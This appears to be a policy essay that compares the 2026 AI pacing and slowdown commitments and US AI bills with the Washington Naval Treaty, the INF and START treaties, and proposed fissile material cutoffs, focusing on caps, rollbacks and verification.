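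The hardest part is deciding what counts as capability research. A test for dangerous behaviour may also reveal how to make a model more useful, and a company could relabel ordinary research as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much than too little. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be the hardest definition to cheat, but would leave companies no way to spend their remaining compute on safety. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

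Amodei prefers a different rule that would let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Lifland thinks the government should have this power but expects disputes over what is safe enough. A compute cap looks like the better first step because auditors can already count chip hours, although people would still argue about borderline research projects.

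### Would the companies keep to it?

Amodei recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days but adopted a wait of only 14 days for Anthropic. The Straits Times attributes the gap to investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and the week before the announcement its shares had fallen below their $83 offering price. OpenAI said its September halt came "at a real competitive cost".

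Earlier promises have held up poorly under this pressure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but a revision in February 2026 dropped the unconditional pledge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies weakened their commitments while rivals were moving ahead, which is when a pause commitment is most needed.

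The new promises are somewhat easier to check, because outside evaluators now work at Anthropic and could notice if researchers used a new model on its third day. But the evaluators cannot penalise anyone, and Anthropic can end its experiment at any time. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were just an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. With their delays since then, the companies have partly met his challenge, but the delays are small enough to leave room for doubt.

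Competition with China limits how much American companies are willing to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as putting that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By that reasoning, the companies could slow by much more than 14 days without falling behind, but not by the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small. Lifland would therefore stop AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China.

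The fear of falling behind may also be exaggerated. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese developers learn from American models, and sometimes steal American methods, so an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. Gan's model of a pause includes the same effect. Amodei would address the fear of falling behind by restricting China's access to chips while American companies slow down, and he supports three bills for this purpose, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

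### Congress and public opinion

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference | Limit on pace? |
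|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Only by holding back releases |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability when models harm third parties | Yes, the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

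The SAFE AI Act is closest to what Amodei asked for, and it has one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the year Larsen and Dean hope to gain. The MONITOR Act would control what companies release, but a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further by forcing a pause and banning the most advanced AI.

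AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, think AI is moving too fast, while only 8 percent think it is moving too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

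These polls measured worry about AI and views on the speed of its development, but not support for any particular limit or what people would give up for it. The nuclear freeze was a much more specific proposal and was also popular, but in August 1982 the House voted for reductions before a freeze.

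## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: scrapping warships and limiting new ones

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, governments scrapped weapons they already had and limited what they could build next, whereas the AI slowdown of 2026 left every existing model in service. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers were faster than battleships but had thinner armour.

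All five countries had fought on the same side in the First World War, but by 1921 the three largest navies were starting an arms race. The United States was building 16 capital ships and had finished one. Japan planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, none more than eight years old. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) reports that Japan's naval budget had grown almost fivefold since 1917.

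### Hughes's offer and the final terms

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships each navy should give up. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 in all, which would leave Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. The three navies would build no more capital ships for ten years. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) records the American offer to scrap 15 unfinished ships on which the country had already spent more than $330 million.

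The treaty kept most of this plan. Its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), set these ceilings in tons:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

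For the three largest navies, this was a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty also limited each ship:

| Type of ship | Largest size, in tons | Largest guns |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 | 16-inch |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000, or 33,000 for two ships | 8-inch |
| Any other warship | 10,000 | 8-inch |

With a few exceptions, the treaty barred its signatories from starting new capital ships until November 1931. After that, a navy could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to the ships they kept, but most could not give them bigger guns or thicker side armour. This was stricter than SALT I, which let each side put better missiles in its existing silos.

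The treaty listed by name the ships that each country would keep or scrap. The lists give these totals for the three largest navies:

| Capital ships | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished before the treaty | 33 | 42 | 20 |
| Finished ships to scrap at once | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Unfinished or planned ships to cancel | 13 | 4 | 14 |
| Ships to scrap when permitted new ones were ready | 2 | 4 | 0 |
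| Fleet after these changes | 18 | 20 | 10 |

A navy had six months to make a ship marked for scrapping unable to fight, by removing its guns, ammunition and other equipment, and another year to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target ship. France and Italy did not have to scrap anything at once.

### Which sacrifices were cheap?

The old ships were the easiest to give up. The 15 American ones were 13 to 20 years old, so the navy would soon have replaced them anyway. The British list included HMS *Dreadnought*, which had made every earlier battleship obsolete in 1906 but had since been outclassed.

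Britain gave up the most useful ships already in service. Nine of the 20 ships it gave up were seven to nine years old, less than half the treaty's replacement age. The youngest finished ship that the United States scrapped at once was 13 years old, and Japan's was 10.

Cancelling unfinished ships saved the cost of completing them and paying their crews, though the money already spent could not be recovered either way. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had concluded that his country could not afford its planned fleet and, as Costlow quotes him, wanted "to scrap it when given a chance". But the cancelled ships would have been among the most powerful in the world. The United States gave up a chance to have the strongest fleet, although Congress might never have paid for it.

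More than half the tonnage that Hughes's original plan would have scrapped, about 1.08 million of 1.88 million tons, was in new ships, nearly all unfinished. Much of the plan was therefore a cap rather than a rollback. An AI company that cancels a half-finished training run likewise gives up money and a possible lead.

The treaty let each country turn two of its cancelled ships into aircraft carriers. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* began this way. The two Japanese carriers later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

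Japan was most reluctant to give up the *Mutsu*, its newest battleship. Hughes wanted to scrap it as unfinished, but Japan said it was complete, and the Japanese public had helped pay for it. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship instead. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, each scrapping older ships when the new ones were ready. The final ceilings for the three navies were 5 percent higher than Hughes had proposed.

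### Why the governments agreed

Cost was the main reason for the naval limits. Britain had large war debts, and in 1919 its government had told the armed forces to assume that there would be no major war for ten years. The United States could afford a naval race, but many voters and members of Congress opposed one. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, President Harding had wanted a larger navy until he met this opposition, led by Senator William Borah. *Disarmament in Perspective*, a 1968 study by the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation for the US arms control agency, concludes that saving money was at least as important as the desire for peace in producing the limits.

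Japan had the most to fear from an arms race. Its naval planners wanted a fleet at least 70 percent as large as the American one, but the treaty gave them 60 percent. Katō accepted this because he expected Japan to fall further behind if the United States started building in earnest. In return, the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain accepted the same limit in Hong Kong. This made it harder for either country to fight near Japan. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt.

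American negotiators also knew how far Japan would go. A secret codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. On 2 December it decoded one sent from Tokyo four days earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, sets out the four positions in the telegram, in Tokyo's order of preference:

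1. A ratio of 10:7.
2. A ratio of 10:6.5.
3. A ratio of 10:6, if Japan could keep the *Mutsu* and the powers limited their Pacific bases.
4. A ratio of 10:6 as Hughes had proposed it, which the delegates should avoid if possible.

The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) says the decoded messages helped the Americans bring Japan to its minimum position. That probably overstates their effect, because Japan got its third position, not its fourth, which was the minimum. Hughes had also told his ambassador in Tokyo on 27 November, before he could have read the telegram, that he would insist on 10:6. Markle argues that the messages mostly confirmed Hughes's existing plan, although telegrams decoded that summer had already suggested that Japan would compromise. Knowing Japan's instructions probably made it easier for Hughes to stand firm. The promise about bases was a small concession because the United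 States had no plans for large ones at the time.

### Checking compliance without inspectors

None of the naval treaties between the wars created an inspection body, and the 1968 study found no sign that the negotiators had considered one. Each government relied on the others' good faith and its own intelligence gathering. Each also had to tell the others when it started and finished building a replacement ship, and give the ship's tonnage and main dimensions. If one country broke the treaty and another found out, the others no longer had to obey it.

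This worked well for counting capital ships. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so it was hard to hide, even from American naval intelligence. CIMSEC reports that by 1920 the service had only 42 staff at home and relied on poorly funded officers at embassies.

It was much harder to tell how heavy a ship was. The treaty measured "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel helped navies whose ships had to cross oceans. But no ship was ever in exactly this condition (Naval Gazing, 2018), so outsiders could not measure its standard displacement directly.

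Japan cheated extensively on tonnage, and Naval Gazing considers its *Mogami*-class cruisers probably the worst case. Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons when the limit was 10,000. These violations gave individual ships an advantage, but they did not let anyone build a secret battle fleet. Ships' performance was also hard for other countries to judge. American codebreakers learned the speed of Japan's modernised battleship *Nagato* from naval messages, which influenced the speed the United States chose for its own new battleships.

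### The race in cruisers

Hughes had also wanted to limit the total tonnage of smaller warships. His plan allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000. Britain wanted more cruisers than the others to protect its empire, and France opposed the plan too. The treaty therefore limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a country could build.

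The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies soon built up to those limits. Japan designed its heavy cruisers partly as substitutes for the battleships it could not have. In much the same way, the superpowers later used MIRVs to add warheads while staying within SALT I's limit on launchers. The Washington treaty ended only the race in capital ships, although Hughes had said that it "absolutely ends" the naval race.

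A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree. In 1930 they reached a deal with Japan at London that set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and cut the battleship fleets to 15 each for Britain and the United States and 9 for Japan. Under the London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers also agreed not to start replacement battleships until the end of 1936, although France and Italy could still build the ones they had been allowed in the 1920s. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits, which therefore applied only to the three largest navies.

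### The ratio and Japan's withdrawal

The London treaty gave Japan about 70 percent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, equal tonnage in submarines, and only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. These terms were better overall than the battleship ratio, but they did not satisfy Japanese officers who objected to any fixed inferiority.

Some Japanese officials had objected to the ratio from the start. According to Costlow, on the day Japan accepted 60 percent, Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, shouted that "war with America starts now". France also disliked its place in the ratio, and when it ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the figures did not reflect the importance of each country's interests at sea.

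The ratio was generous to Japan by one measure, since the United States could have outbuilt Japan by far more than five to three. But Japanese nationalists compared their navy with the American and British ones, not with what Japan could afford. By the 1930s, much of the Japanese public saw the ratio as a sign that Western countries considered them inferior. American officers had come to treat the ratio as the only proper way to measure a fleet. Because the ratio was permanent, Japan's leaders could get a larger share only by renegotiating the treaty or leaving it, however well they complied.

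The Washington treaty would end on 31 December 1936 if any member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. At a new conference in London a year later, it refused to discuss anything else until Britain and the United States accepted naval equality. They would not, and Japan walked out. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

### Did the treaty weaken the democracies?

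Costlow thinks the treaty helped Japan prepare for war. The United States and Britain did not build all the ships they were allowed, partly because politicians expected later treaties to require further cuts and did not want to waste money. American restraint did not slow Japanese shipbuilding and may have encouraged Japan to think it could win a naval race. The democracies began to rearm late and did so slowly. In September 1941 the Japanese government argued for attacking soon because it expected the American navy to overtake its own within about a year.

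This is a good criticism of how the democracies behaved under the treaty, but a weaker one of the treaty's limits, because a navy below its ceiling can add ships without breaking the agreement. Japan's notice also gave the other members two years of warning, and the limits expired nearly five years before Pearl Harbor. The 1968 study attributes much of the delay to public opinion, since voters had become so attached to naval limits that President Roosevelt could not credibly threaten Japan with a new naval race. The treaty may have strengthened that attachment, but Congress was already reluctant to pay for warships before the treaty.

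Naval Gazing (2019) argues that the treaties did not hurt Britain and the United States, despite the cheating. The treaties stopped an expensive race, and none of the three largest navies started a new battleship between 1922 and the end of 1936, apart from the two Britain was allowed in exchange for the *Mutsu*. The pause lasted longer than the promised ten-year "naval holiday".

Without the treaty, the United States might have had a much larger fleet in 1941, but only if Congress had kept paying for it through the 1920s. Many of the extra battleships would also have been nearly 20 years old by then, in a war that aircraft carriers came to dominate. The promise not to further fortify Guam and the Philippines is harder to defend, because the United States could not quickly build major bases there once the treaty ended. But Japan agreed to the treaty partly in return for that promise, and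 Hughes had little reason to expect Congress to pay for those bases either.

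## The INF and START treaties: destroying weapons under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Unlike the naval treaties, which left each government to find out for itself whether the others had scrapped their ships, it let each country send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 reduced the two countries' long-range forces without eliminating them, and provided for similar inspections.

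### Destroying 2,692 missiles

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Both countries had three years to destroy the missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometres and 18 months for the rest. The main Soviet missile was the SS-20, which carried three warheads and moved on a large truck. The American missiles were the Pershing II and a low-flying cruise missile launched from the ground.

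Each side began with a baseline declaration, listing its missiles and launchers, their locations and the dimensions of each type in a memorandum attached to the treaty. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces the memorandum. In the summer of 1988, each side had 60 days to check the other's list on the ground. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American sites.

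The treaty also specified how to destroy each type of missile. Crews burned or blew up the rocket stages and crushed what was left. They sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise and cut up the launchers. Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months. Inspectors from the other side identified the missiles beforehand and watched their destruction. Inspectors could watch a company crush AI chips in much the same way, but watching it delete a model would not show that it had no other copy.

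Once a base had no missiles left, inspectors made a final visit to confirm this. They could return at short notice up to 20 times a year at first, and up to 10 by the end. These inspections stopped in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect.

Each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's factories. The Americans were at Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the Soviet Union had built the SS-20. The plant still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but that looked very similar to the SS-20 from outside. The inspectors had to check that only SS-25s were leaving, as the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II stages.

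### Why zero is easier to check than a number

Under a complete ban on a type of missile, as with Forsberg's total halt, any such missile that an observer sees is a violation. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, the observer also has to know where all the others are at the time to tell whether there are too many. This is especially hard with missiles on trucks, because an inspector may count one twice or miss it.

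A ban also removes the legitimate reasons for having related equipment. A country allowed to keep 100 missiles needs spares, repair shops, trained crews and occasional test flights, and any of these can help it prepare a larger force. Under the INF Treaty, a test flight or training exercise with a banned missile would have been evidence of cheating. A secret force would gradually have become less reliable because its crews could not practise openly.

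Negotiators can also widen a ban to avoid a distinction that inspectors cannot check. Nobody could reliably tell from outside whether a cruise missile carried a nuclear or an ordinary warhead, so the INF Treaty banned both kinds if they were launched from land. In START, by contrast, the United States proposed exempting non-nuclear cruise missiles because the armed forces wanted to keep them. Brent Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, a staff paper he sent to President George H. W. Bush in June 1989, admits that nobody could verify the difference.

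A limit of zero still has weaknesses. Inspectors can confirm that a country destroyed the missiles it declared, but they cannot be certain that it declared them all. The ban also covered only one class of missile, so the Americans had to monitor the Votkinsk gate.

### What START I limited

START I cut each side's long-range forces from between 10,000 and 12,000 warheads, by NTI's count, to a nominal 6,000. New START, a later treaty that took effect in 2011, set much lower limits. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* gives the earlier ones:

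| Limit for each side | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads, as the treaty counted them | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Warheads on missiles | 4,900 | No separate limit |
| Warheads on the largest ICBMs | 1,540 | No separate limit |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | No separate limit |
| Throw-weight, in metric tons | 3,600 | No limit |
| Launchers and bombers, including those not deployed | – | 800 |

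START I's limit of 6,000 warheads allowed each side to keep more than 6,000, because the treaty's rules undercounted the weapons on bombers. Each missile counted as the number of warheads assigned to its type, such as ten. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, although it might carry 16 or more. The first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each but could carry up to 20. Scowcroft's paper estimated that the United States would probably keep more than 9,000 warheads under the draft treaty, a cut of 25 to 30 percent rather than the 50 percent both governments had advertised.

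These rules protected American bombers, but they also did not depend on counts that nobody could make. In *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff*, Davis (1989) calls checking a bomber's load "virtually impossible" because ground crews can change it quickly. A warhead on its own is small enough to store in almost any building, and an inspector who got close enough to confirm that it was real might also learn how it worked. The treaties therefore counted missiles, launchers and bombers, and limited warheads mainly by what these could carry.

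New START went further by counting the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile, though it still counted each bomber as one warhead. Inspectors checked samples of the missiles during up to 18 visits a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each missile also had its own identifying number, which made it harder to hide extra missiles.

Neither START I nor the INF Treaty required anyone to destroy warheads. Under the INF Treaty, each side could remove them before destroying the missile and use them in other weapons. START I also allowed each side to store most of the missiles it took out of silos and submarines, once their launchers were gone, so its cuts were easier to reverse than the INF Treaty's. Davis said START I did not require the destruction of these missiles because years of study had produced no accurate way to count stored missiles, and because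 the United States wanted to keep its own as spares after closing most of the production lines.

START I had twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991). Inspectors could:

- check the original declarations and later updates to them
- visit new bases, bases that had closed and sites where they suspected cheating
- look at the front of a missile to confirm that it carried no more warheads than its type allowed
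- watch the other side destroy or convert launchers
- count mobile missiles after a large exercise
- examine a sample of each type of missile and bomber, so that they could recognise it later

Each side also had to notify the other before test flights and when it moved, converted or destroyed weapons. Neither side could encrypt the radio signals its missiles sent back during tests, which the other side could use to work out how much a missile carried. Inspectors stayed permanently at plants that assembled mobile missiles.

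### How much cheating could a treaty tolerate?

Scowcroft's paper described two standards for judging whether these verification measures were enough. The first, which it called political verification, aims to detect any cheating. The second, effective verification, requires that the United States be able to detect a violation, decide whether it matters militarily and respond before it does any harm.

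The second of these steps was the hardest, according to the paper. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had to decide how much cheating would matter, which they had found very difficult in the past. But the Senate had held the INF Treaty to something close to the political standard and expected START to meet an even higher one. Without a convincing military assessment, the administration might in practice have to accept a standard it could not meet.

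Stricter checks also had drawbacks. The money for factory monitors would probably come out of the defence budget. A right to inspect any suspicious site would let Soviet inspectors into CIA headquarters and the plant that was building the B-2 stealth bomber. For every site the United States excluded, it would have to let the Soviet Union exclude one too. This was the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, but now the American government was worried about its own secrets. Scowcroft's *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* recommended keeping a compromise in which inspectors could demand entry to an agreed list of sites, mostly rocket motor plants. A country could refuse them entry elsewhere, but would then have to try in good faith to settle the concern another way.

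By 1992 the effective standard was largely accepted. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that the military's Joint Staff had repeatedly judged the danger from gaps in monitoring to be low, and the Senate approved START I that October. The standard was reasonable because both sides still had so many weapons that only large-scale cheating would have mattered, and the United States would probably have detected it.

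### Are lower numbers more stable?

The same standard becomes much harder to meet as the limits on weapons fall. Scowcroft's paper gives the example of a country that secretly has 500 extra weapons. This would probably not matter if each side was allowed 10,000, but it could matter a great deal if each was allowed 1,000.

Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose each side has N missiles with one warhead each, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one missile. If the attacker has h hidden missiles and fires everything, the other side is left with

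N − (N + h)/2 = (N − h)/2

| Missiles allowed (N) | Survivors without cheating | Survivors if the attacker hid 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,750 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 500 | 250 | 0 |

A hidden stock large enough to destroy 5 percent of a 10,000-missile force could destroy all of a 500-missile force. Smaller forces also leave less time to respond to cheating, because a country can build a decisive secret stock sooner.

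However, the calculation assumes that the attacker knows where every missile is and that every warhead works. An attacker cannot target submarines it cannot find, so a country with a few hundred warheads at sea could still retaliate after an attack by a much larger force. Low numbers are therefore safer than they appear in the table, as long as the remaining weapons are hard to find.

But weapons that are hard for an attacker to find are also hard for an inspector to count. In 1989 the United States was proposing to ban mobile ICBMs in START because it could not count the Soviet ones accurately. At the same time, it was asking Congress to pay for two mobile ICBMs of its own because they would survive an attack. Scowcroft's paper also reports a proposal to allow only mobile missiles with a single warhead, so that each hidden missile would add one warhead to the Soviet force instead of ten.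 The final treaty allowed mobile missiles but limited them.

The kind of weapon a treaty removes matters more than how many it removes. START I required the Soviet Union to halve its force of very large ICBMs, which carried ten warheads each. These missiles were among the best weapons for a first strike and also tempting targets, so cutting them probably made both countries safer. Equal cuts in submarines would have made both less safe. Below perhaps a thousand warheads, further cuts would need much better inspections, and other nuclear powers would have to join because their arsenals would no longer be small by comparison.

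### Is a reduction harder to check than a freeze?

SALT I's freeze on launchers was easier to check than any of these reductions, because satellites could do the work. A freeze that also covered production, like the one Forsberg proposed, is a closer match:

| What someone must check | Freeze that includes production | Reduction to a number (START I) | Elimination of a class (INF) |
|---|---|---|---|
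| Starting stock | A rough count may be enough | Full declaration, checked on site | Full declaration, checked on site |
| Destruction | Nothing to watch | Launchers, bombers and some missiles | Every missile and launcher |
| Factories | Every plant that makes weapons or parts | Plants that assemble mobile missiles | Plants that make similar missiles |
| Weapons in service | No additions or new types | Numbers, types and sample warhead counts | None may exist |
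| Repairs, spares and tests | Allowed, so hard to interpret | Allowed, with notice of tests | Banned, so evidence of cheating |
| How long the checks last | As long as the freeze | As long as the treaty | Mostly the first few years |

A reduction takes far more work at the start than a freeze. But watching a crew blow up a missile is simple, and most of the difficulty is in making sure there are no hidden weapons or secret production. Inspectors of a full freeze also have to rule out secret production, and the freeze covers many more factories. Eliminating a single class of weapon can therefore be easier to check than freezing everything. If a reduction leaves many weapons in service, inspectors have to check both the cut and the cap on what remains.

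### Why both sides agreed after 1985

The INF talks had made no progress when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In 1979 NATO had decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate over the Soviet ones, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in 1983.

Gorbachev wanted to limit military competition with the United States, and he accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had rejected. In October 1986 he and Reagan discussed allowing each country 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, all outside Europe, and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in principle. In February 1987 it agreed to an INF deal without waiting for agreement on other weapons. By July it had accepted much of the American inspection plan, according to *Intermediate range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). That month it also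 gave up the remaining 100 warheads, which made compliance with the treaty much easier to check.

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, much as Reagan had wanted. This only partly supports his argument that new American weapons would give Moscow a reason to trade. The American missiles had been in Europe for more than a year before Gorbachev took office, and the two sides reached no agreement until after he did.

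START I also depended on pressure within both countries. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the United States promise to stay in the ABM Treaty. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1989–1992, Volume XXXI, START I, 1989–1991* records that in February 1990 two leading senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, warned Bush that Congress would not fund the rest of his new strategic weapons without a major arms control breakthrough. With the Soviet economy collapsing in 1991, Bush told his officials to finish the treaty before that summer's summit. He and Gorbachev signed it five months before the Soviet Union broke up, and it took effect only in December 1994.

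### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over one type of missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty every year from 2014 onwards. The United States later identified the weapon as the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia said the treaty did not cover the missile because its range was below 500 kilometres. A limit of zero did little to help, because the two governments agreed that the missile existed but disagreed about whether it belonged to the banned class. Inspections under the treaty had also stopped 13 years before the first public accusation.

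The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. By the standard of Scowcroft's paper, American intelligence had detected the violation, but five years of complaints had not made Russia give up the missile. In August 2025 Russia also dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy such missiles.

Inspections under New START ended well before the treaty expired. Both sides stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. President Putin later offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

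New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

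The United States and Russia could now add warheads fairly quickly, because the treaties let them keep the ones they took off their missiles. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and make some of its aircraft nuclear-capable again (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). Russia has reason to emphasise American plans, but both countries do have stored warheads.

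In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They agreed to no limits and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no timetable. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi did not repeat this condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. The deal would combine a freeze by the smaller power with a rollback by the larger one, so China would not have to accept its present inferiority.

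## Fissile material: banning new production or also reducing existing stocks

START I and New START limited warheads mainly by counting the missiles and bombers that carry them, because a warhead alone is too small to track. Governments could also limit fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Friess, Kütt and colleagues define it in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* as material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

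Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form bomb makers need. Enrichment plants raise that share, and uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Plutonium forms inside reactors, and reprocessing plants separate it from the used fuel.

A ban on producing either material for weapons would freeze each country's supply. A country that had 500 kilograms of plutonium and used 5 in each warhead could never have more than 100 plutonium warheads. Countries could still melt down old warheads to make new ones, and those with spare material could enlarge their arsenals. France has said it will make new weapons, if necessary, from material it recovered when it cut its arsenal in the 1990s, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). The ban also would not shrink arsenals over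 time, because weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

### The Shannon mandate and the deadlock

No international agreement limits the production of fissile material for weapons, as Podvig (2024) notes in *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*. The UN General Assembly called for one in 1993. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms on which talks could begin.

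The mandate in Shannon (1995), *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, calls for a verifiable ban on "the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons". Some governments thought this covered only future production, while others wanted to discuss material they or their rivals had already made. Shannon got everyone to agree by adding that any country could bring up the issue of existing stocks once negotiations started. In effect, the governments put off deciding whether they were negotiating a cap or a rollback.

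The Conference set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, but it produced no treaty. The United States later withdrew support for a verified ban, then restored it in 2009. That May the Conference adopted a work programme with Pakistan's assent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Playing the Nuclear Game*. Pakistan then blocked the programme, and negotiations never began. Expert groups have since worked out many of a treaty's details, and in December 2023 the General Assembly again urged the Conference to start negotiations. Pakistan took over the Conference's presidency in August 2026 (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament*, 2026).

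### Who would be left ahead?

The IPFM estimates for the start of 2025 show how unequal a production freeze would be:

| Country | Plutonium in or available for weapons, in metric tons | Production for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 88 | Stopped |
| United States | 38.4 | Stopped |
| France | about 6 | Stopped |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | Stopped |
| China | about 3 | Thought to have stopped |
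| India | less than 1 | Continues |
| Pakistan | less than 1 | Continues |
| Israel | less than 1 | Thought to continue |

In *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)*, a 2015 paper for the Conference, Pakistan called a ban that ignores stocks "cost-free" for countries that already have more material than they need. It said such a ban would leave it permanently behind India.

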